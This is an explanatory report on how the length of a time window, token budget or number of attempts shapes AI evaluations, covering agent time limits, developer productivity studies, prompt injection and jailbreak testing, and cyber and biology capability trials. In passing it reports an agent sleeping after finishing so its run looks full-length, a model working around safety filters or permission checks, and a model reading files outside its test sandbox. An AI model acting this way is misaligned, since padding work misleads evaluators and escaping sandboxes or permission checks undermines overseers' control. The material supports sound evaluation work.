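An agent can do more work under a longer time limit, but it may not use the extra time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They removed the original time limits, so the agents usually decided when to stop. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a different requested period each time.

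| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |

Astra kept to the set time best, but it didn't always spend that time working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of its runs and found that in 14 it appeared to finish and then explicitly slept (paused) until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. All 14 runs with sleeping came from a group of 49 that ended on time and involved practical work rather than exam-style questions, so sleeping was fairly common in that group. The sample is small and comes mostly from three of the benchmarks.

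If an agent solves a task in 20 minutes and then sleeps for 40, its throughput is one task an hour by elapsed time and three an hour by time spent working. Inspect's working time may still include the pause, because it counts the time a command takes to run, even if the command only waits. The evaluator has to check the record of the run for such pauses.

The longest period requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same under both for nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher under the longest for only about a quarter. Each agent ran each task only once per period, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

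These results seem to conflict with OWE-Bench, where every model gained from every doubling of the limit. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. AgentTime includes many questions that an agent either can or can't answer, and tasks with a definite end. OWE-Bench uses tasks on which leading agents still had plenty of room to improve, and scores them on measures such as speed and cost, which an agent can nearly always improve a little further. Within AgentTime, too, Fable's running time changed much more with the requested period on open-ended work than on other tasks. The time limit is therefore likely to matter most when the task has no natural end.

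### One long run or several short ones

An eight-hour limit could mean one eight-hour attempt, or sixteen 30-minute attempts from which someone picks the best. Cole and colleagues note that in RE-Bench, an earlier test that compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

They compared one run at the full time limit with two runs at half the limit each, on five of their own tasks with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. From each pair of short runs, they kept the result that did better on the examples available to the agent, then scored it on hidden ones. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher. A half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Always choosing the one with the better hidden score would still have left the short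 runs 3.4 points behind.

The advantage ranged from 13 points on training a language model to zero on two tasks. A larger number of shorter runs might work better on tasks that an agent either solves quickly or not at all. A report that gives a total time should also state the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them.

### Choosing a limit from the curve

Two facts are enough to interpret most curves: whether the score rises when the limit doubles, and how many runs hit the limit.

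| When the limit doubles | Many runs hit the limit | Few runs hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises | The shorter limit cut off useful work | The agent plans around the stated limit, as Opus 5.5 does |
| The score stays level | The agent is making little use of the extra time | The agent has finished, or can't do the remaining tasks |

In a test of what a model can do, the time limit should be long enough that doubling it adds little to the score. If the score is still rising at the longest affordable limit, the evaluator should report that score as a minimum, especially in a test for dangerous capabilities. If the score levels off early, a short limit is enough and saves money.

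A strict time limit is right when the claim is about speed. A company that has to repair its website within 30 minutes of a failure should test agents with a 30-minute limit, on the model service and machines that it will use. Of the three agents in the first example, it should choose C, which solves 50 tasks in that time, even though A and B can each solve 80 with longer limits.

Someone with a long queue of tasks and one machine wants to solve as many tasks as possible per hour. A longer limit lets the agent finish more tasks, but also makes it spend longer on those it will never solve. With a 60-minute limit, agent A solves 80 of 100 tasks in an average of 30 minutes each and spends 60 minutes on each of the other 20. It therefore solves 80 tasks in 3,600 minutes, or 1.33 an hour.

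| Time limit | Solved per hour by A | Solved per hour by C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 minutes | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| 120 minutes | 1.0 | 0.46 |

Agent A solves the same 80 tasks under the 60-minute and 120-minute limits, but the longer limit cuts its throughput by a quarter. Agent C does best with 20 minutes. To compare their throughput, an evaluator should give each agent the limit that suits it, because a shared limit would handicap one of them. C then solves 2.0 tasks an hour and A solves 1.33, but this comparison is only useful if the customer doesn't need the 30 tasks that only A can solve.

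## Measuring output per week when people work with AI

A claim that AI makes programmers or researchers faster is about a team's throughput, which still depends partly on people. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging them into the program. Customers get a change only when the company releases a new version. A tester can count a change when someone writes it, when a reviewer approves it, when customers receive it, or weeks later, once its faults have had time to appear.

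### A queue at the review stage

Suppose a team used to write and release 10 changes a week. With AI it writes 20, but its reviewers can approve only 12. They review the oldest changes first, and the queue starts empty.

| | 2-week window | 12-week window |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 40 | 240 |
| Changes released | 24 | 144 |
| Changes in the queue at the end | 16 | 96 |
| Average wait of the changes released by then | 0.4 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
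| Average wait of all changes written, once released | 0.7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Wait of a change written on the last day | 1.3 weeks | 8 weeks |

Both windows show output up by 100 percent at the writing stage and by 20 percent at release, but the delay depends on the length of the window. The queue grows by 8 changes a week and the reviewers clear 12, so every week adds two-thirds of a week to the wait of a new change. A manager could easily dismiss the wait as temporary after two weeks, but after 12 weeks a new change takes about two months to get through the queue.

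The changes released by week 12 waited 2.4 weeks on average, but this average leaves out the 96 changes still in the queue, which will wait longest. To include their waits, the tester has to follow every change written in the window until its release, as with requests to a model service.

A short window can also understate the gain. If each approved change needs a week of testing before release, the team still releases 10 changes in the first week, as it did before. It then releases 22 changes in two weeks, a gain of 10 percent, and 142 in 12 weeks, a gain of 18 percent.

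Reversals, in contrast, make short windows overstate the gain. Suppose the team has to undo 2 of every 12 released changes four weeks after release, and never had to undo any before using AI. A two-week window contains no reversals, so it shows the full 20 percent gain. A 12-week window contains 16, which cuts the gain to 7 percent. If the tester follows all 144 changes for four weeks after release, 24 are undone, which leaves 10 lasting changes a week, the same as before AI.

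### The first weeks with a new tool

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might be using AI unnoticed. They followed both for 30 weeks and counted commits, the small sets of changes that a programmer saves as one step.

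| Tool | First week | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +87% | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Agents that the developer supervises | +259% | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Agents that work alone | +554% | +85% | +44% | +34% |

Output jumps in the first week after people adopt an AI tool, but most of the jump has little to do with AI. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features. Commits also rose in the first week, by 137 percent, but the subscription had no lasting effect. People tend to adopt tools when they are starting a busy stretch of work, and they try out new tools when they first get them. The researchers therefore prefer the figures for weeks 21 to 30.

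In other cases the early weeks understate the gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted AI tools and 113 never did. It compared each adopter's monthly pull requests before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

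The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That is the rate at the end of the window, and the average over the ten months since the announcement was lower because output was still rising. Output measured from each developer's own start was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine.

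He and colleagues suggest that studies of AI and programming may disagree largely because they use different time windows, since a short window captures only the jump at adoption, which they put at about 12 percent. This is plausible for very short studies, but a three-month study of this company would have found a gain of about 50 percent. The 12 percent comes from a statistical model that separates the jump at adoption from the gain through accumulated use.

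The size of AI's effect is also less certain than the doubling suggests. He and colleagues' main estimate, which strictly controls for company-wide changes each month, is a gain of 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods give average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate isn't statistically significant. Those methods attribute the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI, so they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

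The two studies also differ on why the gain grows. He and colleagues link it to developers' accumulated use of the tools. Demirer and colleagues attribute the late rise among supervised agents mainly to better models, because people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks became much more productive again when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. They tested for an effect in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found one as large as those of the real releases. A longer window therefore gives people time to learn, but it also includes changes in the tool, so the result may not apply to any one version of it.

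### From written code to released software

Demirer and colleagues also counted output at six stages. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

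The study's headline figures, which add up the effects of successive tools, are 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. The commit figure includes agents that work alone, but the release figure doesn't, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, commits increase by about 140 percent, still far more than the 30 percent increase in releases.

Part of the gap may come from the unit of work. A release can contain any number of changes, so a team that releases every two weeks could double the changes in each release without releasing more often. Some of the gap may also come from timing, because the effect on releases built up gradually and 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.

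There is good evidence that review holds output back. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity without an equal rise in software output. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The window can extend past an app's release to include its use. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total stayed roughly level. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The researchers got similar results with other windows, but ratings depend on users' attention,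 so the total doesn't measure how much work the developers did.

### Reviews and reversals at one company

In the review queue example, the team could release all 20 changes a week if its reviewers checked them less carefully. Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

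The delays confirm this. He and colleagues measured the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company shortened the overall delay by sending fewer changes through the slower human review. A count of merged changes would show the gain in speed but not the loss of human review.

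Whether quality seems to have suffered depends on how long someone watches for faults, and the study set no fixed period for checking whether a change was later reversed. He and colleagues instead calculated the share of each developer's pull requests that reversed earlier work. This share didn't rise after developers adopted AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made 1.4 times as many reversals as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

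A rising volume of work can lower the share of changes that are reversed even if quality stays the same. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month and reverses 5 percent of them a month later. In the month when output doubles to 200, the team still reverses only 5 changes, all from the month before, so reversals fall from 5 to 2.5 percent of that month's output. The last changes in the data also had hardly any time to fail.

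For a second check, the researchers used fixed periods, looking at whether developers opened a bug fix in the same project within 7 or 14 days of having a pull request merged. Developers were more likely to open a fix after an AI-written change than after another of their own changes from the same month, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. Once the researchers allowed for this extra activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 percentage points at 7 days and 0.6 at 14, and neither was statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults, but the check would miss a fault that took a month to appear or that a colleague fixed.

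### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR instead timed single tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20 percent. Taking 19 percent longer per task means completing 16 percent fewer tasks an hour. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that these tools take a long time to learn, in which case many of the developers were still in their slow first weeks during the trial.

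That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It estimates that tasks took returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate is 4 percent less.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes these figures as unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Tasks had also become hard to time because some developers ran several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents together and all three tasks are done an hour later, each task is recorded as taking one hour, the same as for a developer who does a single task in that time, even though the first developer's throughput is three times as high.

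A later METR pilot fixed the task and counted only people's active working hours. It randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them to speed up a program that trains an AI model. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure measures the saving in human effort but not how much sooner the work was finished, because an agent can keep running while the person does something else.

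### OpenAI's research-acceleration figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) assessed how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. The figures below, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
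|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of human effort, as in METR's time horizon. The percentages are shares of tasks in two separate months, so they aren't throughput figures. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents easier or harder tasks in October than in March, the share would have changed even with the same agents. The share also depends on the mix of work, since agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

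When agents' success rate doubles, research output can rise by much less. Suppose tasks of this kind make up a quarter of a researcher's work, and the researcher spends the time saved on more of the same mix of work. At a 23 percent success rate, agents do 5.75 percent of the work, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.0575), or about 6 percent. At 46 percent, it rises by 13 percent. Both figures ignore the time spent explaining tasks, checking results and repairing failures, so the real gains would be smaller. The rest of the work still needs people, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

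OpenAI also tracks lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability, which are closer to research output. In its previous report, in September, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the computing power available to researchers had also grown, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed to the increase. The same report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, such a chart shows a success rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

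The pace at which new models improve is a more direct measure of an AI company's research output, but it requires choosing a baseline period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

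*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Suppose a capability score rose by an average of 10 points a year before then, and by 15 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch. A current rate of 24 points a year would be 2.4 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest stretch, so whether the company has crossed a twofold threshold depends on the baseline. Cotra concludes from an assessment of Anthropic that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

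### When to count early

Early-stage counts are useful because they respond within weeks and fewer other things affect them. He and colleagues counted pull requests when developers opened them, because merging also depends on the reviewer. The choice made little difference in their data. The share that reviewers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the estimated effect of adopting AI was almost the same for merged pull requests as for all of them.

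Counts of later-stage output, such as releases, can also be too noisy to detect a real effect. Demirer and colleagues analyzed commits from 17,346 Claude Code adopters, but they could analyze releases only for the 2,800 who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's own supervised agent, commits rose by 43 percent, give or take about 14 points, while releases rose by 1 percent, give or take 16 points. Releases alone don't show whether this tool helped, hurt or had no effect.

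An early count is therefore the better test of whether a tool helps people write code, provided nobody is rewarded for raising the count. The count was an official target at the company He and colleagues studied. The researchers checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

To test a claim that customers will get more software, the tester should take all the changes written in a fixed period, such as weeks 13 to 24 after adoption, and follow each one until its release and for the same period afterwards, perhaps eight weeks. The result will therefore arrive months after the early count. Until then, the length of the review queue is a useful warning. In the example, the queue had reached 16 changes by the end of the second week.

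## Setting the period of exposure in a safety test

A measurement window that is too short makes a system look weaker in a capability test but safer in a safety test, because a safety test counts failures. The tester has to set the exposure, which is the number of attempts, hours or sessions in which a failure or a successful attack could have occurred.

### One attempt or two hundred

Suppose each attack on a system succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

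probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This assumes that all targets are equally easy to break. In the last column below, half of the targets never break and the other half have a 2 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, so the average chance for a single attempt is still 1 percent.

| Attempts per target | All targets break at 1% per attempt | Half never break, half break at 2% |
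|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per target cannot distinguish the two groups, and a test with ten barely can. If some targets are much harder than others, a tester who applies the formula to an average single-attempt rate will overstate the risk from many attempts. The tester can also understate the risk if attackers learn from their failures, because p then rises.

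Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The security company Gray Swan ran a benchmark across 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that had already worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
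| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The ranking is the same at all three attempt counts, so here the exposure changes only the size of the risk. For Fable 5, the formula gives 8.6 percent after 15 attempts, based on 0.6 percent after one. The measured figure is 6.5 percent, which suggests that some scenarios were harder to break than others.

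Gray Swan also tested the models in 40 coding scenarios, where an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each. The results below are for its stronger attacker, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks material for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
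|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would help a lot against an attacker who gets one try but very little against one who gets 200. A report that gave only one of these figures would make the probes look either very effective or almost useless.

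Some scenarios can be much harder to break than others. Without probes, 9.26 percent of an older attacker version's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, each would almost certainly have broken within 200 attempts, but nine never did.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, citing a February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have passed 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, so a long test in one setting may reveal nothing about another.

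### Hours of expert effort

Testers also measure exposure in hours of expert work. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

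A one-hour test would have found a jailbreak for the first model but not for the second. AISI's researchers eventually jailbroke every system they tested, so "no jailbreak found" would have meant only that the testers stopped early. The time needed also depends on the subject of the request. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. A tester who spent an hour on each would wrongly conclude that the biology safeguards couldn't be broken.

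The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the updates.

Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. This is much better evidence than a one-hour test that found none, though a faster team might have found one in the same time. How a team divides its hours also matters. If a jailbreak takes six hours of continuous work to develop, one person working for 74 hours could find it, but 74 people working separately for an hour each could not.

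### Cyber tests with small token budgets

An agent's failure at a dangerous task is reassuring only if the agent lacked the ability to finish, rather than the time or tokens. AISI's cyber tests, most of which limit tokens instead of hours, show how much this can matter. They include short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps.

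The table combines results from three AISI publications of 2026: *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March), *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May), and *More compute, more capability* (July). The 80 percent time horizon is like METR's 50 percent time horizon, but for an 80 percent chance of success.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
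| 80% time horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours with 50 million |
| 80% time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours with 50 million |
| Short cyber tasks | About 8% unsolved with 10 million tokens | That 8% solved with up to 50 million |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step range | No model finished with less than 30 million tokens | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million |

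The task "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete it, which would have been true only for that budget. Even 100 million tokens may be too few to show the models' full ability, since AISI expects performance to keep improving with more.

The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects a capability. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate, a test with one attempt would miss the capability 70 percent of the time, while someone who ran the model three times would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success.

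AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to calculate its time horizons. Without it, the best models complete nearly all the tasks, including the longest, which leaves too few failures to estimate a horizon. The limit also lets AISI compare new models with old ones. These are good reasons to keep a small limit for tracking progress, but the resulting score is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

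The measured pace of progress also depends on the token budget. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small fixed budget understates their ability more than it does that of older models.

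Cost doesn't justify assuming that an attacker would stop at the smaller budget. In the March tests, AISI paid an average of about $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Testing is expensive for evaluators because they repeat many tasks several times with several models, while an attacker may have only one target.

Raising the token budget may have no visible effect if another limit stops the agent first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau can come from a cap on turns or from a timeout. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens per turn and has to stop after 200 turns, it can't use more than 10 million tokens, so raising its budget from 10 million to 100 million won't change its score.

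On some tests, though, performance does level off. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a small budget may be enough for tasks without such feedback.

### Biology trials that last hours or weeks

Trials of whether AI helps novices to do dangerous biology compare two groups, one with AI and one without. A longer trial doesn't always make the AI look more dangerous, because the group without AI also has more time to succeed. If everyone needs 6 weeks to finish a task with AI and 10 weeks without it, only the AI group will finish in an 8-week trial, but both groups will finish in a 12-week trial.

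| Length of trial | Finished with AI | Finished without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 100% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 100% | 100% |

The AI saves four weeks in every case, but only the eight-week trial shows a difference in completion rates. Researchers therefore need to record when people finish each step as well as how many have finished by the end.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The paper notes that earlier laboratory studies were rare, and that they were short, had at most ten participants, or both. This trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models from mid-2025.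 Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first row represents four people with AI and five without, so the trial had little power to detect an effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

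The groups differed more in their recorded progress. The AI group completed the cell culture task about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial can't show whether a longer period would have turned this progress into more completed tasks or let the internet group catch up.

The study does show that early signs can mislead. In a task that involved choosing materials, the AI group submitted its first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the internet group. Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. A two-week trial that relied on the speed of requests or on participants' opinions would have made the AI look more helpful.

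An on-screen trial gave a different result. Scale Labs reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed an internet-only group on complex biology tasks and exceeded trained experts on several benchmarks. Participants had hours rather than weeks. The difference in results can't be attributed to the length of the trials, because answering questions on a screen doesn't require the manual skills that participants needed in the laboratory.

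A more recent trial used Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's model with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Teams, including experts, had 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

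At eight hours a day, 15 working days are 120 hours, 7.5 times the length of the trial. But the 15 days are the graders' estimate rather than the measured time of a group without AI. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have helped people produce a plan much faster without making the plan workable. The time saved also matters less if an attacker can wait three weeks.

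### What a clean record can rule out

A test with no failures still allows some failures in later use. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Therefore,

95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean hours = 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 failures an hour, or about 26 in a year of continuous running (8,760 hours). If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 hours without a failure would have been unlikely. The bound is not an estimate of how many failures to expect.

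To bring the bound down to one failure a year, a tester would need about 26,000 hours without a failure, or three years with one copy of the system. A hundred copies could supply those hours in 11 days, but the shorter test would miss any failure that appears only after a copy has run for a month.

The same bound works for attempts. Anthropic gave attackers 10 attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.27 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 24 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts in one scenario are probably not independent, though, so counting scenarios is more cautious. This gives an upper bound of 3/110, or 2.7 percent of scenarios broken within ten attempts.

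Testers also need to check that the attacks reached the system they are judging. In Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some requests that Fable 5.1's safety filters block. In the coding test with the older attacker, this happened for 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, although the test had 8,000 attempts. None of those 369 attacks succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 0.8 percent on Fable 5.1's attack success rate, compared with 0.04 percent if it had answered all 8,000 without a successful attack. The overall success rate of 9.26 percent is still the right figure for the product, because its users also receive the older model's answers.

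The upper bound on the failure rate rises to 4.7/n after one failure in n attempts and 6.3/n after two. In a test of attacks on agents operating a computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. The bound for Fable 5.1 is 0.22 percent, above the 0.18 percent measured for Opus 5, so the test doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer. Anthropic interprets the results the same way. The successes also came in two scenarios for Fable 5.1 and only one for Opus 5, so counting the scenarios with a successful attack would reverse the ranking.

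### Easy sessions and late discoveries

Including sessions in which a system has little opportunity to fail lowers its measured failure rate, just as including idle hours does. Suppose agents A and B never fail in easy sessions, but A fails in 5 percent of hard sessions and B in 3 percent.

| Agent | Easy sessions | Hard sessions | Failures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% |
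| B | 500 | 500 | 15 | 1.5% |

A looks three times as safe as B because it had fewer hard sessions, but B is safer in the sessions where failure is possible.

Real incident rates can be hard to interpret for the same reason. While monitoring the new model's use inside the company, Anthropic found that it worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (individual model responses). Most responses probably gave the model no reason to work around anything. If only 1 in 100 did, the rate among those could be as high as 1 percent. A long task also contains many responses. With 200 responses per task, a rate of 0.01 percent per response could mean incidents in as many as 2 percent of tasks.

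The figure is still useful for estimating how many incidents the company would see with the same mix of work, but less so for predicting what would happen if the company gave the model more tasks that its permissions don't allow.

An incident can also happen within the window but be discovered only after the count. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner noticed that the model had read files outside its isolated test environment. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. A count of Fable 5's incidents that closed before its successor was tested would have missed this one. Anthropic adds that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught this incident and several others in cyber evaluations. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low rather than very low, because the disclosures of the cyber incidents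 made it less certain.

When incidents are discovered late, the incident rate can seem to fall even if it is constant. Suppose three incidents occur every month, and investigators find one in the same month, one a month later and one two months later. At the end of March, they know of all three incidents from January, two from February and one from March, so the rate seems to have fallen by two-thirds. By the end of May, they will know of all nine. A tester who can wait should therefore count incidents by the month in which they occurred, and allow two months after the period ends for the rest to be discovered.

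### How much exposure is realistic

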